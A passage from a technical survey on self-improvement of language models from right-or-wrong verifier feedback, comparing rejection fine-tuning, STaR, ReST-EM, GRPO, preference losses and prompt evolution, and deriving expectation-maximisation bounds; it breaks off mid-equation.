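Chen and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward, from methods that fit a distribution of data. This clearly separates derivations, but it is a poor way to classify algorithms, because different derivations can produce the same update. Rejection fine-tuning and REINFORCE without a baseline have nearly the same update, and Chen and colleagues prove that the updates of NFT and GRPO are identical when the model makes only one update per batch of answers.

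**Using answers from the current model** separates everything else in the table from fine-tuning on demonstrations, but methods do this to different degrees. Samineni and colleagues describe an early form of rejection fine-tuning that sampled answers once and trained on them once. GRPO and PPO often make several updates per batch, so by the last update the answers come from a slightly older model. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately mixes sources. Each group of eight contains one expert demonstration, three answers from a larger model and four from the model in training, and GFT normalises the advantages of all eight within the group, as GRPO does. Offline reinforcement learning is a recognised field that works from stored data, so fresh answers can't be essential to the term "reinforcement learning".

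Chen and colleagues see the use of wrong answers as the practical difference between rejection fine-tuning and GRPO. But it cannot define reinforcement learning, because REINFORCE, which everyone accepts as reinforcement learning, ignores wrong answers when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline. Barto and Dietterich suggest a related test, in which a reinforcement learner must compare the rewards of at least two actions, while a supervised learner can compute its gradient from one example at a time. GRPO passes this test because of its group baseline, but REINFORCE without a baseline fails it.

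A method can also use wrong answers without training on any of them. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts each question twice, and the trainer then fine-tunes it on an expert's demonstration, weighted by one minus the pass rate. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both do. The method samples fresh answers, verifies them and makes use of failures, but it isn't self-improvement because the model learns from the expert's answers.

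**Exploration.** In its basic form, every algorithm in the table except fine-tuning on demonstrations explores only by drawing random answers, without the bonus for unfamiliar answers that gave reinforcement learning its proven advantage in the sharpening theorems. Exploration happens in the sampling step, before the update, so a trainer can improve it whether or not the algorithm is called reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues noticed that drawing a fixed number of samples per question fills the training set with answers to easy questions. When they varied the number according to how often the model succeeded and how large its gradients were, training converged two to four times as fast. The change helped both a version of rejection fine-tuning and GRPO.

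**Credit for separate steps.** A chess player who loses has to work out which of forty moves was the mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory is about this problem, and Samineni and colleagues argue that training on a verifier's marks leaves it out. A language model's state is only the text so far, and each new token changes it in a completely predictable way. The reward comes at the end, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. They conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit, a one-off choice in which the question is the context and the whole answer is a single action.

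The description is accurate for a model that writes one answer and stops. It fits less well when a model runs code or searches the web while answering, because the text then includes results the model didn't write. Even where the description is accurate, it doesn't exclude the training from reinforcement learning. Textbooks usually treat bandits as the simplest reinforcement learning problem, and the search for a phone signal has no sequence of dependent moves either.

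The lack of separate credit has practical effects. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token. With the advantage of −0.58 from the counting example, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets −0.0058, and each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of that. Samineni and colleagues argue that this sort of weighting caused the growth in answer length that DeepSeek had attributed to the model learning to reflect and check its work.

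A value function predicts the final reward from a partial answer. PPO trains a second network to do this, so it can give different tokens different advantages. For decades, much of the field consisted of methods for estimating value functions. Defining reinforcement learning by them would exclude GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, because GRPO doesn't use one.

No single column in the table sorts the algorithms the way people usually classify them. Marking only REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO as reinforcement learning requires using the column on how the objective is written, and that property has the least effect on what happens during training.

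### Supervised fine-tuning rewritten as a policy gradient

Some researchers remove the boundary from the other side and treat imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin with the gradient for a demonstration $y^\star$, which is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$. They rewrite it as an average over the model's own answers:

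$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ equals 1 if the sampled answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because the average is a sum over all answers, with each term multiplied by the answer's probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. That probability cancels the denominator, and the indicator removes every term except the one for $y^\star$, which leaves the left-hand side. The right-hand side has the form of a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

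If the model gives the demonstration a probability of 1 in 100, a match turns up once in 100 samples on average and counts 100 times as much. A solution of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$, so a trainer who relied on sampling would need more than 50 trillion answers on average before the first update. Davis and Recht give a similar construction, in which the trainer samples until the model happens to produce the labelled output, and they concede that it is not very practical. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need this sampling because the trainer already has the text.

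Wu and colleagues present the identity only as a "theoretical lens", but it led them to suspect that the weight of one over the probability was harmful, since it becomes enormous when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. They cancelled the weight by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's probability, a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning. When trained on demonstrations this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained an average of 15.66 points across five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 2.09 under ordinary fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while the new method raised it to 8.56%. In 2026, Gan and colleagues started from the same identity and chose a milder correction, which reduces the weight only for tokens below a set probability.

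Dynamic Fine-Tuning is also an awkward case for anyone who defines reinforcement learning by its objective. Applied to a whole answer, the corrected gradient is $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$, which is the gradient of the expected reward for matching the demonstration. The method therefore maximises an expected reward, at least before Wu and colleagues split the correction by token for numerical stability. But the model does not generate any answers during training or receive scores for them.

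If every likelihood method counts as reinforcement learning because its gradient can be rewritten in this way, then so do copying solutions out of a textbook, rejection fine-tuning and NFT. The claim that only reinforcement learning allows self-improvement would then be true but empty, because no likelihood method could be a counterexample. If GRPO is instead a form of supervised fine-tuning, as Samineni and colleagues classify it, then supervised learning achieved everything that DeepSeek-R1 achieved, and the claim is false. Neither relabelling changes the algorithms or their scores, so neither can count as evidence.

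### The case for keeping a distinction

Rewriting the gradient obscures a difference in what the trainer needs. To compute the exact-match reward, the trainer needs the demonstration itself. A verifier needs only a way to recognise a right answer, such as the number 47 or a set of tests. Barto and Dietterich note that in some tasks, such as master-level chess or running a national power grid, few or no people can perform well but people can still score the result. Demonstrations are scarce for such tasks, and rewriting the gradient doesn't supply them, because the identity assumes one for every question.

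Their other argument is that copying an expert doesn't teach a program to recover from mistakes. They imagine a program that learns to steer by copying an expert driver. The expert never lets the right-hand wheels leave the road, so the training data contain no examples of getting back on. One small error takes the program into a situation it has never seen, and it may crash even if it was 99.99% accurate on the expert's data. A program that learns from its own driving encounters those situations during training.

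Language models have a similar problem. A model trained on demonstrations learns to continue an expert's correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Training the model on its own answers reduces this mismatch. Rejection fine-tuning reduces it only partly, because it keeps answers containing mistakes only when the model still reached the right result. GRPO also trains on answers in which a mistake led to a wrong result, but it only makes those answers less likely, without showing the model how to recover.

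This is a good reason to treat learning from demonstrations and learning from scored attempts as different. It does not justify separating policy gradients from likelihood methods, because likelihood methods such as rejection fine-tuning and NFT also learn from scored attempts. Barto and Dietterich themselves wrote that researchers do not fully agree on the boundary, that modern algorithms can blur it, and that striving for definitive definitions may not be useful.

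### Which claims can be tested

Whether rejection fine-tuning "is" reinforcement learning is a choice of words, and so is the statement that learning from a verifier's marks is reinforcement learning by its nature. No experiment could overturn either. Other versions of the exclusivity claim name a particular ingredient and say that self-improvement fails without it, and those can be wrong:

- **Likelihood training on selected answers cannot improve a model.** The 2022 experiment with PaLM-540B already contradicts this, since fine-tuning on majority-vote answers improved the model without a policy gradient.
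- **Self-improvement needs a value function, or separate credit for each step.** The success of GRPO, which has neither, rules this out for mathematics problems with a checkable answer.
- **The model must learn from its wrong answers.** Some improvement is clearly possible without them. Whether a model can improve as much, or for as long, is a matter for experiments that compare rejection fine-tuning with methods that also use the mistakes.
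- **The answers must come from the current model.** A test would apply one update rule to fresh answers and to old ones, leaving everything else alone.
- **A policy gradient achieves something that no likelihood method can match.** This is the strongest version still open to test. It would need both kinds of method to start from the same model and use the same questions, verifier and number of samples, and the likelihood method would have to be allowed to learn from wrong answers too. Otherwise a win for the policy gradient might only show the value of the extra data.

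## How verifier feedback has been used in training

Researchers trained models on right-or-wrong feedback for years before anyone called the practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The scores of these systems show which ingredients have been enough to improve a model, and roughly how much each one helped before the gains stopped. They don't settle which method is best, because few of the systems had a closely matched counterpart trained another way.

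### Keeping the right answers

The idea behind most of these systems comes from a board game. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play Hex, in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. The only feedback is who won. Their method, expert iteration, pairs the network with a slow search program that looks ahead before choosing a move:

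1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of board positions.
2. At each position the search program runs 10,000 simulations, using the network's preferences to decide which moves to examine most closely.
3. A new network learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict how often the search tried each move.
4. The search program switches to the new network, and the loop starts again.

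The network improves by imitating the search, which finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. The stronger network then improves the search by guiding it towards promising moves. Anthony and colleagues call this a reinforcement learning algorithm, although the network learns only by imitation.

Expert iteration produced stronger players than REINFORCE from the same starting network, and did so sooner. The final player, which combined the network with search, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. However, the comparison with REINFORCE doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because only expert iteration had a search program to learn from. Language models rarely have an equivalent. Most later methods used a cruder substitute for search, sampling answers and discarding those the verifier marked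 wrong.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used right-or-wrong feedback to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Their training questions came with answers but no reasoning. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer.

The model would otherwise learn nothing from the questions it got wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for the reasoning again, a method they call rationalization. If the model now reached the right answer, they deleted the hint and stored the reasoning as though the model had produced it without help. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on all the reasoning they had kept and used the resulting model to start the next round.

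In the counting example, a model whose one attempt gave 53 would learn from the answer key that the answer is 47 and have to find a derivation that reaches it. It might notice that it had counted the multiples of 15 twice, or it might write something muddled that happens to end in 47. Either way, this hint gives the model more information than a verifier's mark of 0, which would only rule out 53.

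On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, STaR reached 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without them. The same model reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, with no reasoning, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% when fine-tuned the same way. The hints made much less difference on GSM8K, where STaR scored 10.7% with them and 10.1% without, while the model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 5.8%.

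Because the fine-tuned baseline did no reasoning, part of STaR's lead over it may come from reasoning before answering. The filter also let through some bad reasoning, since a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to collect more right ones, the models got worse, because more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. STaR remains a common point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main baseline and describes it as often having a high "calibration cost", meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

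Rejection fine-tuning and RAFT, both from 2023, drew several answers to each question instead of using hints. According to *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the original rejection fine-tuning first fine-tuned a model on human solutions, then sampled answers from it in a single round, added the right ones to the human solutions and trained again. Because the training data included human solutions, the results can't show what a model's own answers would achieve alone. RAFT works through the questions in small batches and trains on the highest-scoring answer to each question.

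Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left human solutions out of the training set and repeated the loop. In their method, ReST-EM, Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, prompted with a few worked examples. The researchers kept at most ten right answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and used that copy to write the next batch. In their early experiments, STaR's hints had produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

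Test accuracy on MATH rose by 6.34 points for the larger model, PaLM 2-L, and by 5.94 for PaLM 2-S. With a majority vote over 64 answers, PaLM 2-L's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. In a smaller experiment with about 5,000 questions, Singh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on one human solution per question and another on one correct answer per question that the model had written itself. The second copy did better. They suggest that the model's own answers are closer to what it would naturally write.

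That result is evidence against the view that supervised learning can at best match its demonstrator, since the same supervised update worked better without the demonstrations. But PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on solutions from PaLM 2-L than on its own, so a model's own answers aren't always the best available. The larger model's solutions probably helped more because it had solved more of the questions. Singh and colleagues didn't run a policy gradient on the same problems, so their work shows only that supervised training on verified answers was enough for a gain.

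### How much the filter matters

All these methods assume that the model improves because the verifier has cleaned its training data. Salas (2026) tested that assumption directly in *Governance Records as Supervision* and got unstable results.

The task was to repair a workflow, in this case a plan for restacking blocks, after an unexpected change. An independent program, VAL, checked whether each plan worked. The model, Qwen3-14B, can either reason at length before answering or answer straight away. Salas let it reason, gave it up to eight attempts at each of 32 problems, and collected one accepted plan for each of the 24 problems it solved. He then fine-tuned the same model on those 24 plans to write plans straight away.

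On 80 new problems, the original model solved one without reasoning and 30 with it, while the fine-tuned model solved 57 without reasoning. Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds, and every resulting model solved between 45 and 70 problems. If training had no effect, the chance of all eight scores changing in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or about 0.008.

Salas went back to the 24 solved problems to find out what selecting plans with the verifier had contributed. The model had written 52 correctly formatted plans for them, some right and some wrong. He made three training sets, each with one plan per problem, and tested the models trained on them on 160 new problems.

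| Who chose the plans | Right plans among the 24 | Problems solved, first run | Problems solved, average of eight later seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 64% | 39.0% |
| The model, without VAL's verdicts | 20 | 43% | 35.8% |
| Nobody: an arbitrary well-formatted plan | 15 | 34% | 27.3% |

The advantage in the first run looked decisive but did not hold up over eight later seeds. The plans VAL had chosen clearly beat the model's own choices in two seeds, clearly lost in one, and made no clear difference in five (p = 0.37). They clearly beat the arbitrary plans in four seeds and made no clear difference in the other four (p = 0.07), which missed the threshold Salas had set in advance.

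The replications undermine the belief that cleaner data reliably yields a better model, at least with a couple of dozen examples. They do not show that wrong answers are harmless in training data, since the averages still favour the clean set. The test was also narrow. For 13 of the 24 problems there was only one plan to choose from, so all three sets contained it. All three also left out the eight problems on which VAL had rejected every attempt, so even the "arbitrary" set depended partly on the verifier.

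### Learning from the wrong answers

On hard questions, filtering discards most of a model's answers. Hosseini and colleagues found a way to use the discarded answers without changing the basic loop. In each round of their method, V-STaR, they sampled 16 answers per problem and trained the model on the correct ones. They also saved every answer, and after three rounds they used the saved answers to train a second model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. At test time, the main model writes 64 answers and the second model picks one, so the system can use feedback from earlier problems even when a new problem has no answer key.

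Hosseini and colleagues report that V-STaR improved on earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of those comparisons are uneven, because V-STaR chose from 64 answers while STaR and rejection fine-tuning had one attempt each. V-STaR also beat majority voting over the same number of answers, a fairer comparison, on GSM8K, although its lead began to shrink beyond 64 answers.

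This design still trains the model that writes answers only on right ones, and uses the wrong ones to help train a second model that chooses among answers. Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether the second model, which they had trained with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, could write answers itself. They found that its ability to solve problems soon declined.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran into the same weakness and found a remedy. Each round, they had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to every GSM8K training problem, matched right solutions with wrong ones to make ten pairs per problem, and minimised

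$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here $y^+$ is the right solution, $|y^+|$ is its length, and $y^-$ is the wrong solution. The model at the start of the round is $\pi_t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the pair, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the last term.

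The part before the last term is the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the two solutions' log-probabilities. Suppose both start at −20. If training moves the right one to −22 and the wrong one to −40, the gap grows from 0 to 18 and the loss falls, even though the right solution has become about seven times less likely. Pang and colleagues found that under DPO alone, the right solutions did lose probability as training went on. The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right solution, and it stops this drop in probability.

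| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right solutions, one round | 65.2% |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the added term, four rounds | 81.6% |

Pang and colleagues also suggest why training on right solutions alone helped only modestly. It raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, presumably because the two share most of their wording. Training therefore also has to make wrong solutions less likely relative to right ones.

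On GSM8K, the model did not learn from its own work alone. It produced no right solution to some problems, so Pang and colleagues added the human solution to the set of right solutions for every problem. They also ran the right-answers-only method for a single round, so its 65.2% is comparable to the 73.1% their own method scored after one round, not to the 81.6% it scored after further rounds.

Pairing has a practical drawback, which is that a question contributes nothing unless it has both a right and a wrong answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss that takes answers one at a time, each with a label of good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, let

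$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted. The loss is then

$$\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\right]\ \text{for a good answer},\qquad \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\right]\ \text{for a bad one}$$

The log-probability of a good answer has to rise by more than the general drift, and that of a bad answer by less. A log-probability can fall without limit, but because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, lowering a bad answer's further soon barely improves the objective.

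The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. For the two right and six wrong answers in the counting example, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ to between 3 and 4.5. With such weights, they could discard 90% of the good examples and still do better than DPO had with all of them. This is encouraging for hard problems, where right answers are scarce.

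Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and KTO on the chat model Zephyr, which scored 39.0% on GSM8K before this training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. The labels came from a judge's preferences rather than a verifier. The researchers took a stored set of general conversations in which the judge had preferred one answer to another, and labelled the preferred answer good and the other bad. The experiment shows that a model can learn from single good-or-bad labels with a likelihood-based loss, but this was not self-improvement, since the model was learning from other models' text.

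### Where the gains stopped

Nearly all the methods that work in rounds made most of their progress early. Pang and colleagues' four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. A fourth round of V-STaR added 0.3 points on a set of programming problems. ReST-EM improved only slightly on MATH after its first round, and on APPS, another set of programming problems, the second round made the model worse. In one of Salas's artificial workflow tasks, the number of problems solved out of 48 rose from 9 to 21, then 33, then 35.

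Without hints, STaR trains the model only on questions it can already answer, so progress ends when a round brings no newly solved questions. Overfitting can also stall progress. In ReST-EM, accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily with each round, but accuracy on new problems did not. The overfitting was worse on APPS, which has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing one fixed set of questions limits the gains from further rounds.

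Extra rounds of training improved accuracy more than extra data from a single round. When Singh and colleagues drew three times as many answers from the original PaLM 2-L and trained once, it scored 40.3% on MATH, against 41.0% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in their first round and got 74.8%, while two normal rounds got 78.0%. Both results suggest that training on answers from the improved model helps more than training on additional answers from the old one, although Singh and colleagues' gap is small enough to be chance, and they could not repeat the runs to check. Neither result supports the claim that answers must always come from the current model, because in both systems the model trained for a whole round on answers from its predecessor.

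### Policy gradients and the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

GRPO shortens that delay by generating new answers for every batch, rather than collecting answers to the whole question set before training, so the feedback covers the model's latest mistakes. Guo and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet been fine-tuned on instructions or solutions. They rewarded only a right final answer and the use of a prescribed format. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

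R1-Zero's gain was far larger than that of any earlier method, but it started from a much stronger model and used much more computation. Guo and colleagues did not compare it with rejection fine-tuning of the same model on the same questions, using answers sampled from an equally recent version of the model. Their result therefore shows that a policy gradient can produce large gains from right-or-wrong feedback, but it does not show whether the policy gradient was responsible for them.

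R1-Zero was also unpleasant to read, and it mixed languages within an answer. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues went through four stages:

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable solutions.
2. They trained the result with GRPO on questions with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They sampled many answers from the model that came out of stage 2 and kept the right ones, about 600,000 in all. To these they added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned on the whole collection.
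4. They ran reinforcement learning again, using verdicts where an answer could be right or wrong and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage is large-scale rejection fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than to the model from stage 2, so any gains from the first round of reinforcement learning could reach the final model only through supervised training on filtered samples. The final model, R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME.

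People often cite R1 as proof of what reinforcement learning can do, and reasonably so, because a model improved by reinforcement learning produced the 600,000 answers used for fine-tuning. But the pipeline is also evidence that supervised fine-tuning can transfer such an improvement from one copy of a model to another, so its final score can't be credited to either method alone. By 2026 researchers were combining the two methods more closely. Gan and colleagues, for example, put an expert demonstration and the model's own answers into the same GRPO-style group.

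### Rewriting the prompt instead of the model

Some methods learn from verdicts without changing the model's parameters. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use verbal feedback, and separates those that change parameters from those that don't. In Reflexion, an early method from 2023 that leaves parameters unchanged, a model writes notes on its failures and uses them in later attempts. Tayal and colleagues report that Reflexion reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They call this kind of method reinforcement learning even though it computes no gradients.

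Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, turned the same idea into a systematic search for better prompts. GEPA begins with a simple prompt and keeps a growing pool of variants:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the model with it on a few training questions.
2. Give a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any comments from the grading program, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
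3. Try the new prompt on the same questions. If it scores no better, discard it.
4. Otherwise, test it on a separate set of questions and add it to the pool.

In the first step, GEPA draws from the prompts that hold the best score on at least one question, favouring those that do so on many, rather than always choosing the prompt with the highest average. It does this because a prompt that is mediocre overall may contain the advice needed to solve a particular kind of problem. When the budget runs out, the trainer keeps the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

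The prompts it produces contain the kind of practical advice an experienced colleague might give. In one task, the model had to search for documents in two steps, and the original instruction for the second search was one line. The evolved version is a page long and includes the advice that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

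Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, including mathematics, instruction following and answering questions that require information from several documents. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at the training questions. GEPA used as few as one thirty-fifth as many, and scored 6% higher on average and up to 20% higher on individual tasks.

GEPA had more information to work with than GRPO. When a program fails to compile, GRPO receives a 0, while GEPA can also receive the compiler's error message. Agrawal and colleagues consider this difference central, because a language model can read an explanation that a policy gradient can't use. Their comparison therefore doesn't test learning from right-or-wrong marks alone. They also note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a comparison at 24,000 doesn't show how well GRPO would do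 with more.

GEPA also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A trainer can save and reuse the evolved prompt, but the improvement disappears when the model is run without it. By the conditions for self-improvement set out earlier, GEPA improves the system around the model rather than the model itself.

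## Proofs about training only on right answers

Most of the systems described so far improved by imitating their own right answers. It isn't obvious that this has to work, because the model learns only to do what it already does some of the time. Researchers have proved that it does under ideal conditions, where the trainer knows the probability of every answer and can fit any distribution exactly.

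### A lower bound on the pass rate

The oldest proof is in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997), which studied a reinforcement learning procedure from 1989 that doesn't follow a gradient. Dayan and Hinton mapped the procedure onto the statistical method of expectation-maximisation to prove that, under certain conditions, it always raises the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalised the idea for controlling robots, and Singh and colleagues applied it to language models in ReST-EM.

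Take a single question $x$ with pass rate $J(\theta)$, and choose any probability distribution $q$ over answers. Multiplying and dividing each term of the pass rate by $q(y)$ gives

$$\log J(\theta)=\log\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)}{q(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)}{q(y)}=\mathcal{L}(\theta,q)$$

The inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92, while the average of their logarithms is 0.69.

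With marks of 0 and 1, $q$ must give wrong answers no weight, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For right answers the reward is 1 and drops out, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,q)=\sum_y q(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

The last sum doesn't involve the model's parameters. The other is the objective of supervised fine-tuning, with target texts drawn from $q$.

Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, writes out the gap between the two sides:

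$$\log J(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta,q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^\star_\theta),\qquad q^\star_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)}{J(\theta)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The distribution $q^\star_\theta$ is the model's own, with the wrong answers deleted and the rest scaled up to add to one. Expectation-maximisation alternates between two steps:

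1. Keep the model $\theta_t$ fixed and set $q_t=q^\star_{\theta_t}$, which closes the gap.
2. Keep $q_t$ fixed and train the model to raise $\mathcal{L}$. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own right answers.

Putting the steps together gives

$$\log J(\theta_{t+1})\ge\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1},q_t)\ge\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,q_t)=\log J(\theta_t)$$

so the pass rate cannot fall. Training doesn't have to find the best possible parameters, since any rise in the supervised objective is enough.

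Suppose the model in the counting example can write only two right texts, each with probability 0.125, so its pass rate is 0.25. Then $q_t$ gives each text a weight of one half. If fine-tuning raises one text's probability to 0.3 and lowers the other's to 0.1, the bound guarantees a pass rate of at least $2\sqrt{0.3\times0.1}$, or about 0.346, while the actual pass rate is 0.4.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, reaches a similar result without taking the logarithm of the reward. It uses the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The proof there concerns a reward for matching a demonstration, but the same steps work for a verifier's marks and give

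$$J(\theta)\ge J(\theta_0)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\left[R(x,y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In the example this guarantees a pass rate of only 0.33. It also becomes looser as the model moves further from where it started.

Actual training only approximates these steps. Yao and colleagues show that sampling answers and keeping the right ones is a valid way to draw from $q^\star_\theta$, so the kept answers to any one question are a fair sample, though there may be few or none. Fine-tuning can also fall short. STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model in every round, and the retrained copy might fit the latest right answers less well than the model that generated them. If so, the middle inequality fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

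Xu also tested a practical algorithm based on the bound. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2% on a set of harder competition problems after training with this algorithm, compared with 73.0% after training with GRPO. But the algorithm subtracts the average reward, which gives wrong answers negative weights. The bound does not allow negative weights, so the result is weak evidence about training on right answers alone.

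### Conditioning on success

The bound shows that imitating one's own successes doesn't hurt, but not how much it helps. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out the size of the gain. Success conditioning means replacing a policy by the distribution of its own actions given that they ended in success. For a language model, an action is the next token $a$ and the state $s$ is the text so far. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the original model $\pi_0$, continuing from $s$, ends with a right answer, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same probability once it has added the token $a$. Bayes' rule then gives the new policy:

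$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\mathbb{P}(a\mid s,\,R=1)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose the model has correctly written that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. With probability 0.25 its next word is "but", after which it corrects for the double counting and reaches the right answer, 47, in 70% of cases. Otherwise its next word is "so", and it reaches 47 in only 10% of cases. The overall chance of success from here is 0.25. Conditioning on success raises the probability of "but" to $0.25\times0.7/0.25$, or 0.7, and lowers that of "so" to 0.3.

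Supervised fine-tuning on right answers has $\pi_+$ as its target, because no other distribution has a lower expected loss on those answers. What Russo adds is that $\pi_+$ also solves a problem of a kind familiar from reinforcement learning. Trust-region methods, a family that includes PPO, estimate how much a change of policy would help and limit the size of the change, since the estimate is reliable only near the old policy. The estimate is

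$$G(\pi)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a)-V(s)\right]$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected number of times the old policy visits state $s$. The bracket is the gain from choosing token $a$ and then carrying on as before.

Russo measures the size of a change by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

and sets the limit using a quantity called action-influence:

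$$\mathcal{I}(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a)\text{ over }a\sim\pi_0}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

Action-influence is large when the choice of token makes a big difference to the chance of success. It is zero when every token the model might choose leads to success equally often, and also when the model always chooses the same one. The theorem is that $\pi_+$ exactly solves

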